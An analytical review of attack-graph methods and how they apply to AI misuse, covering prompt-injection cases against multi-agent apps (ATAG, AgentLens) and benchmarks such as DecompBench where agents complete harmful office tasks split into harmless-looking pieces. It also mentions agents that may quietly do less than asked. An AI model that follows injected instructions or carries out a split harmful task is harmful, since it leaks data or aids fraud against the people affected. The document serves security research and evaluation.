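Jha and colleagues check a proposed blocking set by deleting its steps and testing whether any path still leads to the goal, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. When removing steps never helps the attacker, a blocking set without superfluous steps is easy to find. One can block every step, then restore them one at a time, keeping a step blocked only if restoring it would make the goal reachable. But depending on the order, this may end up blocking both the password and the flaw when blocking the foothold alone would have been enough.

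Finding the smallest blocking set is much harder. Thirty steps have more than a billion subsets, and Sheyner and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case. Jha and colleagues showed that it is equivalent to the "minimum hitting set" problem, which is to find the smallest collection that includes at least one item from each of many lists. Here each list contains the steps of one successful attack.

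The fewest steps we must block is easy to compute in a tree where every step appears only once. To block an AND node, we block the branch that needs the fewest blocked steps. To block an OR node, we block all its branches and add up their numbers. This method can overcount when branches share steps. If we treat the invented network as two separate chains, "foothold and password" and "foothold and database flaw", each chain needs one blocked step, which suggests two in total, but blocking the foothold stops both chains.

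Jha and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They repeatedly pick the step that occurs in the most attacks not yet blocked. If no step occurs in more than d attacks, the resulting set is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d times as large as the smallest blocking set. For d = 10, this bound is about 2.9. They choose security measures the same way, since a defender doesn't remove steps directly and one measure may remove several.

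### How likely is success?

Wang, Islam and colleagues, in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, give each step a probability p, the chance that an attacker can and will carry it out once all its conditions hold. From these they calculate P, the chance that an attacker gets as far as a given point in the graph. If a step e needs the conditions c₁ and c₂, then

P(e) = P(c₁) × P(c₂) × p(e).

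If either of two steps e₁ and e₂ brings about a condition c, then

P(c) = P(e₁) + P(e₂) − P(e₁) × P(e₂).

The subtraction corrects for attackers who manage both steps, because the sum counts them twice. Both formulas treat the probabilities they combine as independent.

Suppose that the foothold in the invented network succeeds with probability 0.5, that an intruder with a foothold can use the password with probability 0.4, and that such an intruder can exploit the database flaw with probability 0.2. Given the foothold, both routes fail with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.52. The chance of reaching the database is

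0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.26.

If we instead calculate each route's probability of success from the start, the password route has 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the database route has 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Wang and colleagues' formula for alternatives then gives 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.28, which is too high.

To see why, imagine 100 intruders. Fifty gain a foothold. Of those, 20 could use the password, 10 could exploit the flaw, and 4 could do both, so 20 + 10 − 4 = 26 succeed. Both routes depend on the same foothold, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The formula assumes that only 2 intruders could do both, as if each route needed a separate foothold.

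The error goes the other way when an attacker needs both the password and the database flaw. The correct probability is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, but multiplying the probabilities of the two routes gives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, half the true probability. Compositional harm has this AND form, so a careless calculation would tend to understate its probability.

An exact calculation considers each shared step once as a success and once as a failure, then combines the results. This is easy with one shared step, but each additional one can double the number of cases, so twenty can produce about a million. Loops cause a related problem because an intruder may return to a machine they already control. Wang and colleagues handle loops by following sets of attackers through the graph, so that they count no attacker twice.

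The figure of 0.26 is also correct only if the intruder tries the second route when the first fails. An intruder with only one attempt would choose the password and succeed with probability 0.2. Jha and colleagues handle such choices by calculating the attacker's best strategy. Their method works even if the analyst knows only some of the probabilities, because it leaves the remaining choices to the attacker, which gives a worst case.

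### Limits of the method

A calculation on an attack graph covers only the steps someone put into it. Schneier suggests having another person check a finished tree for omissions, and admits that an attack may still be missed. InformIT's *Proactive Intrusion Prevention and Response via Attack Graphs* describes a tool, Topological Vulnerability Analysis, as mapping all possible paths into a network. Yet in a published example from this tool, Lippmann and Ingols found a recommended fix that wouldn't have worked. According to the graph, removing one file-copying program would stop the attack, because the intruder used it to fetch other software. But an intruder could have fetched the software in many other ways that the model didn't include.

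Missing steps affect some results more than others. A route to the goal whose steps are all real is dangerous even if the graph omits other routes. But one missing route can invalidate a finding that the goal is out of reach, or that a set of steps blocks it. The administrators who left three flaws unrepaired relied on such a finding. That finding held only while the workstations were limited to trusted people, and an outsider with a stolen password could have made the flaws matter again.

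Even for networks, the input is hard to get right. One researcher whose work Lippmann and Ingols review needed ten minutes to two hours per flaw to work out what exploiting it requires and makes possible. MulVAL takes this information from a public database, which saves that work but limits what its rules can express. MulVAL's first version covered 84% of the flaws catalogued for one version of Linux. It had no rules for flaws that only leak or alter information, because the database didn't specify which information an attacker could obtain or change.

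The probabilities in an attack graph are often guesses, and a ranking of defences can depend on them. Sheyner and colleagues arbitrarily assigned each kind of attack a chance of detection, and calculated that an intruder could take over the database machine unnoticed with probability 0.2. Monitoring the traffic between the two target machines reduced this to 0.025. A detector on the database machine itself reduced it only to 0.16, because they had assumed it would notice the last step 20% of the time (0.2 × 0.8). If they had guessed 90%, the probability would have been 0.02 (0.2 × 0.1), and the detector would have looked slightly better than the traffic monitor.

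Steps can also depend on each other in ways that the arrows don't show. In Wang and colleagues' example, the same attack on a file-transfer service appears in three places, each with a probability of 0.8. An attacker who lacks the skill to carry it out on one machine probably lacks it on the others, but the calculation treats the three as independent. Lippmann and Ingols call independence an "unlikely assumption" in their review of another method. Unlike the shared foothold, a shared skill isn't a point in the graph, so a more careful calculation on the same graph wouldn't correct the error.

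Network size is less of an obstacle than it was in 2005, when Lippmann and Ingols found no system that had analysed more than 20 machines. Compact graphs like MulVAL's solved much of this problem for reachability, but they still contain too many routes to list. A graph with ten stages and two alternatives at each stage has only 20 steps but 1,024 routes. An earlier MulVAL routine that produced attack paths one by one ran into this growth on a real network of 20 machines.

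## How have attack graphs been used to assess AI so far?

Researchers have applied attack graphs to AI in two ways. Some map the weak points an attacker could exploit in an application built around a language model, much as MulVAL does for a network. Others break a kind of misuse, such as a ransomware attack, into a chain of steps and estimate how much AI helps the attacker with each step. In this second use, the attacker uses the AI system rather than attacking it, as in a decomposition attack.

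### Mapping an application with ATAG

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extended MulVAL to applications in which several agents work together. An analyst describes the application as a list of facts: which agent receives the user's request, which one produces the final output, which agents pass data to each other, and which exchange data with the internet. The list also includes the language model behind each agent, that model's known flaws, and any missing guardrail, such as a filter on incoming text.

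No public catalogue listed flaws by model version, so Gandhi and colleagues compiled their own. Each record lists an attack, the model version it works on, the damage it does and, where the source reports it, how often it succeeded. The database had 44 records covering 37 model versions, so at least 30 versions had only one record. If the database has no record of an attack on a model, someone using ATAG can't tell whether the model resists the attack or nobody has tried it.

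ATAG's rules combine these facts. Under one rule, an agent is open to prompt injection if it takes user input, its model has the relevant flaw, and it has no input filter. Under another, a compromised agent can mislead the next agent if that agent can reach the internet and its model has a suitable flaw.

Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two applications. In a trip planner, one agent reads the traveller's request, a second researches the destination on the web, and a third writes the itinerary. The attacker slips an instruction into the request that sends the research agent to a malicious travel blog, and the finished itinerary directs the traveller to a place the attacker chose. In an email responder, an outsider sends a message that gets the reply-drafting agent to search the mailbox and send back confidential material.

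The resulting graphs contained both attacks, which Gandhi and colleagues take as validation. But they had written separate rules for misinformation and data leakage, and these rules follow the two attacks almost step by step. The case studies show that MulVAL's language can express attacks on agents, but not that ATAG would find an attack its designers hadn't thought of.

ATAG also scores each path by multiplying the scores of its steps, and takes the highest score where several steps lead to the same result. Multiplying treats the steps as independent, but every agent in both applications ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. If one trick works on that model, the others may well work too, so the scores may be too low.

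### Testing the paths with AgentLens

In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a program that builds a graph from an agent's source code instead of an analyst's description. The points are the agent's functions, tools and memory, and the arrows show which parts call or pass data to which others. The program labels points with possible weaknesses, which it takes from public vulnerability databases and an AI coding agent's scan of the code. It also records guardrails that might stop an attack, such as permission checks.

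AgentLens then searches for paths from a place where outside text can enter, such as an uploaded file, to a dangerous operation, such as running a system command. For each path, a language model writes a test attack and embeds it in up to five turns of realistic work. AgentLens runs the test and reports a vulnerability only if the agent does something it should not. Security experts review the findings.

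AgentLens produced 70 paths across five widely used coding agents and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. An audit took about 40 minutes per agent. In one case, a project's README file gave an internal network address as the location of some documentation. The coding agent, Aider, asked the user to confirm the download but never checked where the address led.

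The number of suspected flaws was a poor guide to the number of paths. Goose, one of the agents, had 303 points with possible weaknesses but only 12 paths, while Aider had 60 such points and 19 paths. The same mismatch is an old argument for using attack graphs instead of lists of flaws to assess networks.

Comparisons with other tools also favour AgentLens. On Langflow, a program for building AI applications, it found 11 vulnerabilities, while a tool that tests single prompts found 3 and a tool that only reads code found none. Lv and colleagues also collected 20 known vulnerabilities in an agent called OpenClaw. AgentLens found 15 of them, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, the model it uses, found at most 2 when it worked alone. The model may have seen some of these published flaws in training, but that should have helped it when it worked alone too. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities AgentLens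 missed in the five coding agents.

The paths in AgentLens contained about two weak points on average, and every path in one agent, MetaGPT, had exactly one, so many paths involved little combination. AgentLens is therefore good evidence that a graph helps an auditor decide what to test, but weaker evidence about harm that requires combining several parts.

Other graphs of this kind differ mainly in what they record. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break* (2026) draws trees of attacks and defences and rates the paths with standard scores for how easy a software flaw is to exploit. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) drew a small graph around each of 23,866 sensitive operations, such as running a command, in published agent software. Of the 22 behaviours Cui examined more closely, one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was still pending, and guardrails contained the other 20. The 22 were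 not a random sample, but they show why a dangerous operation in a graph should not count as a vulnerability until somebody has tested it.

In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (May 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues proposed a unified graph for investigating what an agent did. One layer holds the lasting parts of the system, such as models, tools and long-term memory. A second holds the goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions from a run. An investigator starts from a suspicious point, traces backwards to its source and forwards to its effects, then checks details such as who authorised the action. Li and colleagues reconstructed four staged attacks in this way.

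The second layer brings the graph closer to representing decomposition attacks, because it contains the agent's outputs as well as its components. It can also distinguish a file deletion that the user requested from one that a poisoned document caused. But in a decomposition attack the user requests every action, so tracing each one to its source would lead to an authorised person with an ordinary request.

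### When nothing is broken

The points in these graphs are mostly components and flaws, and the attacker is often an outsider who has to get malicious text into the system. Someone who splits up a harmful task is an ordinary user who doesn't need any component to fail or any guardrail to be missing, so the points in a graph of that attack would be answers the model is allowed to give.

ATAG's published rules can't represent misuse through individually harmless outputs, because every rule for an attack requires a recorded flaw in some agent's model. For a chatbot with no recorded flaws, ATAG would derive no attack, however much harm a user could do with the chatbot's answers.

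The remedies also differ. A developer can fix Aider by making it check addresses before it downloads anything, which barely affects honest users. A permitted answer has no defect to fix, so the provider can only withhold it from everyone, including honest users.

Lv and colleagues observe that a model's output can look harmless and still lead to an unsafe operation when the software around the model handles it carelessly. Better software would solve that problem, but it wouldn't stop a person from copying several correct answers into one document.

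### Google DeepMind's attack chains

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind set out to find where AI would make cyberattacks cheaper. They examined over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past break-ins, and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks that overload a service. They favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

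They divided each attack into the seven stages of the Cyberattack Chain, a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. They then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate how many days of work and how much money each stage of thirteen famous attacks would take a typical Google security expert without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total.

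| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious tools) | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 of 13 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing the data) | 18% | 5 of 13 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 of 13 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 of 13 |
| Command and control (directing the malicious software) | 6% | 3 of 13 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 of 13 |

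The cost of an attack chain is the sum of the costs of its stages, so AI can save no more at any stage than that stage's share of the total. If AI halved the cost of weaponization, the whole attack would become about 18% cheaper, while halving the cost of installation would save less than 2%.

These shares are based on few judgements. Only one expert made the initial estimate for six of the thirteen attacks, though a second gave feedback. Including one attack, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, raised the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000.

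Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges that cover the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including 40% of those on avoiding detection and about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them work at a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. That conclusion applied to early 2025 and no longer describes current models. Their criticism of testing methods is less dated. They pointed out that most tests concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected stages such as reconnaissance and evasion, where AI might also help.

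The results are solve rates, but the framework is meant to estimate how much an attacker saves. A model that solves 30% of a stage's challenges doesn't necessarily make that stage 30% cheaper, since the attacker may still need an expert for the rest.

### SaferAI's risk models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further and estimated harm in dollars. The team, led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by powerful states. For each one,

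expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

To estimate the chance of success, they started from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of what real attackers do, which has 14 broad tactics such as "initial access" and "lateral movement" (going from one machine to another). They included a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. If there were several ways to carry out a tactic, they distinguished between attackers who can try them all and attackers who have to choose one.

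The researchers considered full attack trees but rejected them because a tree would have to describe one particular computer network, which could not represent all the networks that attackers target. There is also little data at that level of detail, and experts would have had to estimate an impractical number of probabilities. Each finished model is a Bayesian network, a graph whose points represent uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend on others, without forming loops. The attack itself is still modeled as close to a single chain.

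If every step is necessary, the chance of success is the product of the chances of the steps. Suppose an attack has three steps with chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.95:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.095.

If AI raises the first chance from 0.2 to 0.4, the product doubles to 0.19. If AI instead raises the last one from 0.95 to 1, the product rises by only about 5%, to 0.1. Improving a step that almost always works makes little difference, however well the AI performs it.

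Multiplying the chances works even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each step's chance is estimated given success in the earlier steps. Murray and colleagues therefore asked experts how likely each step was to succeed if the previous one had.

#### Where the numbers came from

The starting values, which assume that AI gives attackers no significant help, came from past incidents, published statistics and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked experts how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a given step of the attack if they used a model that can solve a certain hacking task from a benchmark. Nine of the 43 experts they approached answered for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. These experts gave up to 50 estimates each, discussed them, and then revised them.

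Asking human experts about all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both the humans and the model assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower by as much as 70%. These quantities are multiplied together, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, the estimated harm would be 97% too low. The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the model did, sometimes more than ten times larger.

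*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, reports that the model gave similar estimates when it received results from two benchmarks that test similar skills. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but they can still be wrong about what attackers will do.

#### What they concluded

The AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The cause of the increase varied between scenarios, with AI sometimes helping attackers make more attempts and sometimes helping more of the attempts succeed. The tactics that gained most from AI were initial access, execution (running malicious code) and impact (the final damage).

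The count of seven is weaker evidence than it seems, because Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably. The two decreases, in state espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies, are also doubtful. For these scenarios, the model that acted as an expert generated arguments that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But its ranges also tended to be narrower than those of the starting estimates, which in itself lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

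Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar calculation to compare the danger levels at which AI companies promise stronger safeguards. They multiply the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They chose illustrative values for each kind of attack themselves. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a threshold.

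These models come closer to capturing decomposition attacks than the maps of applications do, because they count what a user achieves with an AI's help. But they assume that the attacker has full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that future versions could multiply the result by the chance of getting such access, for instance through a jailbreak. This factor would be zero for an AI with perfect refusals, although the AI could still help with most of the steps of a split task.

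### Listing the steps of a split task

No published study appears to have computed misuse risk from a full attack graph over permitted outputs. DecompBench comes close, since it represents harmful tasks as graphs of harmless steps, but its purpose is to test agents. In a risk graph, the starting facts would be what the attacker already knows and can do, each step would be a request with its answer, and the goal would be the harmful task. Methods developed for network attack graphs could then find routes and blocking sets, though filling in the graph is the difficult part.

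A provider has no inventory of harmful tasks and the ways to split them, whereas a network scanner can list machines and their flaws, and AgentLens can read an agent's source code. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that risk analysis works in fields such as nuclear power because engineers can specify most failures in advance, which isn't possible for general-purpose AI. The AI field also has no agreed state of the art for risk modelling, although the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires "state of the art" methods.

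Cybersecurity is the easiest place to start, because ATT&CK already describes how real attackers work. Even there, the steps are far larger than the pieces of a split task. "Initial access" is one step in SaferAI's models, but an attacker might ask an AI dozens of questions to achieve it. A graph that shows only the tactic can't show which of those questions matter.

Records of past misuse could supply some of the smaller steps. The cases that Rodriguez and colleagues list include questions about character encoding in a file-sharing program and routing rules in a web framework. These look like ordinary programming questions, and the researchers could connect them to an attack only because they knew who was asking. Such records cover only the attackers a company has identified, so a graph built from them would lack the routes that undetected attackers took.

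### What one answer is worth

SaferAI's models divide the credit for an increase in harm among the steps. Each step's share depends on the logarithm of the factor by which its chance of success rose. In the example with three steps, if AI made both improvements, the step that went from 0.2 to 0.4 would get about 93% of the credit and the step that went from 0.95 to 1 about 7%.

Scoring a model's answers in the same way fails when an attacker starts with no chance of success, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. The usual alternative is to add the answers one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one contributes. This is the general form of the Shapley value, which SaferAI's method is based on.

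That average can hide whether withholding one answer would stop an attack. Suppose an attacker needs two answers and can get neither elsewhere. Whichever arrives second makes the attack possible, so each gets half the credit, and withholding either one stops the attack. If either answer would be enough on its own, whichever arrives first makes the attack possible, so each still gets half the credit, but withholding only one doesn't stop the attack. Only the AND or OR in the graph distinguishes the two cases, which is a good reason to want a graph as well as scores.

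Measuring the contributions would also take a lot of work. Testing every combination of six answers requires 2⁶ = 64 versions of the experiment, each with enough participants or simulated attackers to give a reliable result. Benchmarks wouldn't avoid this work, because they test whether a model can solve a whole hacking challenge, whereas an attacker who splits a task may get only a small part of the solution from each answer. SaferAI's models treat every step as a success or failure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers often succeed partially, and partial success would be the normal case when each answer supplies only a small piece.

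### Textbooks and other models

An attacker can often get the same information from a textbook, a search engine or another model. In a graph, these sources and the answer from the provider's model would meet in an OR node. The value of the answer is then how much it adds to the other sources. If an attacker would complete a step with probability 0.8 without the answer and 0.9 with it, the answer increases the chance of the whole attack by 12.5%. If the probability were only 0.1 without the answer and still 0.9 with it, the chance of the whole attack would increase ninefold.

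SaferAI's models use as their baseline a world in which attackers get no significant benefit from AI. That baseline is sensible for estimating the total harm AI causes. But a provider deciding whether to withhold one answer needs a baseline that includes textbooks and competitors' models. As other models improve, withholding the same answer becomes less valuable.

The OR node also limits what a provider can block, since the provider controls only one of the sources leading into it. If all the necessary steps are available elsewhere, the provider cannot block the attack just by withholding its own answers. It could still make the attack slower or more expensive, but a graph of what is possible would not show this. The cost estimates of Rodriguez and colleagues would be more useful for that.

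An attacker can also use other models alongside the one being assessed, instead of in place of it. Jones and colleagues point out that even a well-aligned model may therefore add a lot of risk that an assessment of that model alone would miss. Anterola and colleagues include a factor for how a company releases a model, for example through a public service or as a free download, but it scales the harm from the whole attack and doesn't show which model the attacker used at each step.

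### An attacker who changes the plan

Withholding an answer reduces risk less if the attacker can switch to another route. Suppose an attacker has time for only one of two routes, which succeed with probabilities 0.3 and 0.25. If the provider blocks the better route, the attacker takes the other and the risk falls from 0.3 to 0.25. If we assumed the attacker's plan was fixed, we would wrongly calculate a risk of zero.

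A graph with both routes gives the correct answer, and security engineers have long calculated attackers' best choices this way. But the calculation covers only the routes that somebody has entered. On a network, a new route usually requires a new flaw or a changed connection, but someone questioning a language model can create one by dividing the task differently or moving one part to another model.

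AI can also change which step matters most. In the example with chances of success of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.95, the first step leaves the most room for improvement. Once a model makes that step certain, the second step becomes the bottleneck. A safeguard on the first step then protects a step that attackers no longer find difficult.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out how defenders might respond, and that criminals' habits change quickly. For example, one ransomware group used to encrypt its victims' data as well as steal it, but now increasingly just steals it. The researchers expect that analysts will have to keep updating such models and eventually replace them. AgentLens can audit a new version of an agent in under an hour because the source code contains most of the necessary information. Analysts updating a graph of permitted answers would have to find new ways to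 split each task and re-estimate what every answer contributes. SaferAI's round of expert estimates for a single scenario took weeks or months.

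## What happens when harmful tasks are built as graphs of harmless steps?

Kothamasu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built the harmful tasks in DecompBench from graphs of ordinary office actions, such as querying a database or posting a message. They gave the tasks to seven agents, first as whole requests and then in pieces. Six of the agents refused at least 88% of the whole requests, but completed between 43% and 68% of the tasks when given them in pieces.

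DecompBench measures how often attackers succeed in getting chatbots to do dangerous things, and its designers leave defences to later research. Williams (2026), writing for the university in *A Browser Extension for Users, a Stress Test for Developers*, overstates this by reporting that the benchmark prevents such attacks.

### Four criteria

Most earlier collections of harmful tasks for agents were not designed with splitting in mind. If a researcher splits such a task afterwards, one of the pieces may still give the goal away, or the pieces may not resemble anything a real attacker would do. Kothamasu and colleagues therefore set four criteria for their tasks:

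- The undivided task is clearly harmful.
- It takes several steps that depend on each other, so no single action completes it.
- No piece is a harmful instruction by itself, but all the pieces together complete the task.
- The undivided task is too hard for a weak model without safety training.

The last criterion is there because an attacker has no reason to split up a task that they can get a freely available model to do in full.

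### From 335 capabilities to 253 tasks

The agents worked in a simulated company with databases, file storage, a code repository and a chat service. Programs scanned the documentation of these services and produced a list of 335 capabilities, each a single action such as modifying a file. Each is listed with what it needs, what it produces, and which of ten roles it can play in an attack. 91 of the capabilities can help an attacker find out what a system contains, while only six give access to passwords or similar secrets.

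Kothamasu and colleagues describe all 335 capabilities as neutral. That seems generous for a few of them, such as deleting audit logs, though administrators sometimes have good reasons to do that.

Chaining capabilities at random produces incoherent tasks, so the researchers wrote 101 templates by hand. Each template has a harmful goal, a target such as source code or database records, and a directed acyclic graph of abstract steps. The graph's one-way arrows show which steps need data from others, and they never form a loop. The templates cover eight kinds of harm, including data theft, financial crime, harassment and tampering with evidence.

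A program then turned the templates into specific graphs by giving each step a capability with a suitable role. If one step produced data in a form that the next couldn't use, the program inserted a conversion step. Some steps were optional, so one template could produce graphs of different lengths. The program discarded duplicates, and a language model rejected graphs that didn't resemble any plausible attack. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote a description of the harmful goal for each remaining graph and filled in the names of files, tables and employees. The researchers checked all the results by hand and ended up with 253 tasks.

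Some templates produced far more tasks than others. Financial crime has nine templates but makes up 22.1% of the tasks, and evidence tampering has 13 templates and makes up 24.5%. Data theft has 29 templates and at most 13% of the tasks. Nearly half of the benchmark consists of variations on 22 templates, so it provides less independent evidence than 253 unrelated tasks would.

### How seven agents did

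GPT-4o also split the tasks into pieces, without seeing the graphs. The agents received the pieces one at a time and lost all memory of the conversation after each. Changes to files and databases remained, so a later piece could use the results of an earlier one. The researchers reset the simulated company before each new task.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent passed every checkpoint for the task. A checkpoint is a condition such as "this record is now in the database". There were about 1,030 checkpoints, or four per task. Programs checked three quarters of them, and GPT-4o judged the rest, either wholly or in part. GPT-4o agreed with one of the researchers on 91% of a sample of 150 judgements.

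| Agent | Refused, undivided | Refused, split | Attack success rate, undivided | Attack success rate, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

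A split task counted as refused if the agent refused any of its pieces. Tasks had six pieces on average, so if refusals were spread randomly, the first six agents refused only about 1% to 3% of the pieces. That is close to the roughly 3% that the three guard models flagged.

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused the most split tasks and completed fewer than their companies' smaller models. After reading the records of these runs, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed the failures to "overthinking". Reluctance may also have contributed. The researchers treated every failure without an explicit refusal as a lack of ability, which would include cases where an agent did less than it was asked without saying so.

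By that definition, inability caused between 68% and 97% of the failures on split tasks, depending on the agent. For instance, agents sent malformed commands, or misread a colleague's reply and passed the wrong value to every later step. GPT-5-mini failed in this way 198 times over three runs, and 57% of these failures began in the last third of the pieces. Nobody in the test checked the results between pieces. A human attacker who did might have noticed some of these mistakes, so the success rates could be too low.

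The table also makes the refusals of undivided tasks look more complete than they were. Claude Opus 5 refused 244 of the 253 tasks but passed 13.7% of all checkpoints, or about 140. The nine tasks it didn't refuse would normally have only about 36 checkpoints in total. Either the agent often did part of the work before refusing, or it could pass some checkpoints without doing anything harmful. This problem affects the attack success rate less, because an attack counts as a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint.

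*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026), another benchmark, shows a similar pattern for programming. It gave nine coding agents 199 attacks, each split into three routine programming jobs, then tested whether the finished software contained a flaw that an intruder could exploit. The agents completed between 53% and 86% of the attacks and refused only twice in all the runs where the attacks were split this way.

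### A neutral label on a harmful request

The labels on the points in DecompBench's graphs don't specify tables or values, so "insert rows" could describe recording yesterday's delivery or adding a backdated entry to an audit log. An analyst can't tell from the label whether the finished request is harmless.

The guard models rated about 97% of the pieces harmless, but in a separate stage GPT-4o had worded the pieces to look harmless. The graphs alone did not guarantee harmless requests.

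Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, found the same limitation in a graph of 914 tools from 30 online services. They write that a path through the tools "does not determine whether its execution will be safe", because the same steps can share a document with a colleague or expose it to a stranger. They used the graph to find paths that might end in harm and built a realistic situation around each one. On average, the four agents they tested caused harm in only 19.2% of these situations.

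More detailed graphs would help distinguish many thefts from ordinary transfers. MulVAL's facts about a network identify particular machines and programs, and a graph of requests could likewise identify the table an agent reads and the address to which it sends the contents. The added detail would help less with forgery, because whether a log entry is backdated depends on when the event happened, which a graph of requests would not normally record.

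Abstract labels matter less if an analyst only wants to know whether an attacker can reach the goal, because the calculation uses what each step makes possible, not how harmless it looks. They matter a great deal when a provider has to decide what to refuse, because it can't refuse every request to insert rows into a database and can't tell from the label which few it should refuse.

### One plan per graph

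Kothamasu and colleagues used their graphs to construct tasks, not to calculate risk. They report no probabilities for the steps and no blocking sets, and they did not test whether a graph's shape predicts which attacks succeed. They compared tasks with different numbers of pieces and found no consistent trend in the success rates. But GPT-4o split the tasks, so the number of pieces is weak evidence about the graph.

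The graphs would also need to include alternative plans before such calculations could be useful. Each finished graph describes one plan for reaching the goal. If every step in that plan is necessary, blocking any one of them stops the attack, so finding the smallest blocking set is trivial. An attack graph is useful because it also contains the alternatives, such as the reused password and the database flaw in the invented network. To add alternatives to DecompBench's graphs, somebody would have to collect different plans for the same goal and merge them.

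Even then, it would be hard to say which step an agent had refused. GPT-4o never saw the graphs, so the pieces it produced may not match the graphs' steps. One piece might cover two steps, or one step might take three pieces. To estimate a graph's probabilities from the test results, a researcher would first have to match the pieces to the steps.

### Were the split tasks simply easier?

Splitting a task hides its purpose, but it also turns a long job into several short ones. An agent might therefore complete more tasks when they are split, even if it never refused anything.

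Qwen3-Coder-30B is the best test of this, because it refused only 23.8% of the undivided tasks. It completed 15.7% of all the undivided tasks, which is about 21% of those it did not refuse. If it had stopped refusing and nothing else had changed, its success rate would have risen to about 21%. It actually rose to 32.0%. Fewer refusals therefore explain about 5 of the 16 percentage points, and the remaining 11 probably came from easier steps. (This assumes that the refused tasks were about as hard as the others.)

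The same calculation for GLM-5.3 suggests that fewer refusals explain about half of its increase. It completed seven (27%) of the 26 undivided tasks it did not refuse. When the tasks were split, it completed 56% of those it did not refuse. Twenty-six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but GPT-5-mini's results also suggest that fewer refusals are only part of the explanation. In an average run, it went ahead with about 30 undivided tasks and completed none.

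So the jump from almost 0% to as much as 68% doesn't measure only how well splitting hides an attacker's purpose, because splitting also makes each step easier. Developers should care about the difference because better safety training can fix only the missed refusals. The advantage from easier steps should shrink as agents get better at long tasks, since they will need less help dividing up the work.

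Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the undivided tasks to the weak model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters whose safety training had been removed. It refused none of the tasks but completed none of them either, passing only 5.9% of the checkpoints. This is some evidence that, on these tasks, removing refusals does not make up for a model's lack of capability.

But the researchers didn't test this model on the split tasks. Since the pieces are easier, it might have completed many of them, and an attacker would then need the guarded models only for the rest. Estimating misuse uplift would require that comparison. The model is also a very weak baseline. Qwen3-Coder-30B is freely available too, and it completed almost one in six of the undivided tasks with its safety training intact.

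### Could the agents have known?

Kothamasu and colleagues' experiment shows that an agent's own refusals offer little protection when an attacker sends each piece of a harmful task from a different account. They also conclude that current safeguards fail to reason about intent that builds up over several requests. Their experiment can't show this, because the agents lost their memory after every piece and so had no earlier requests to reason about.

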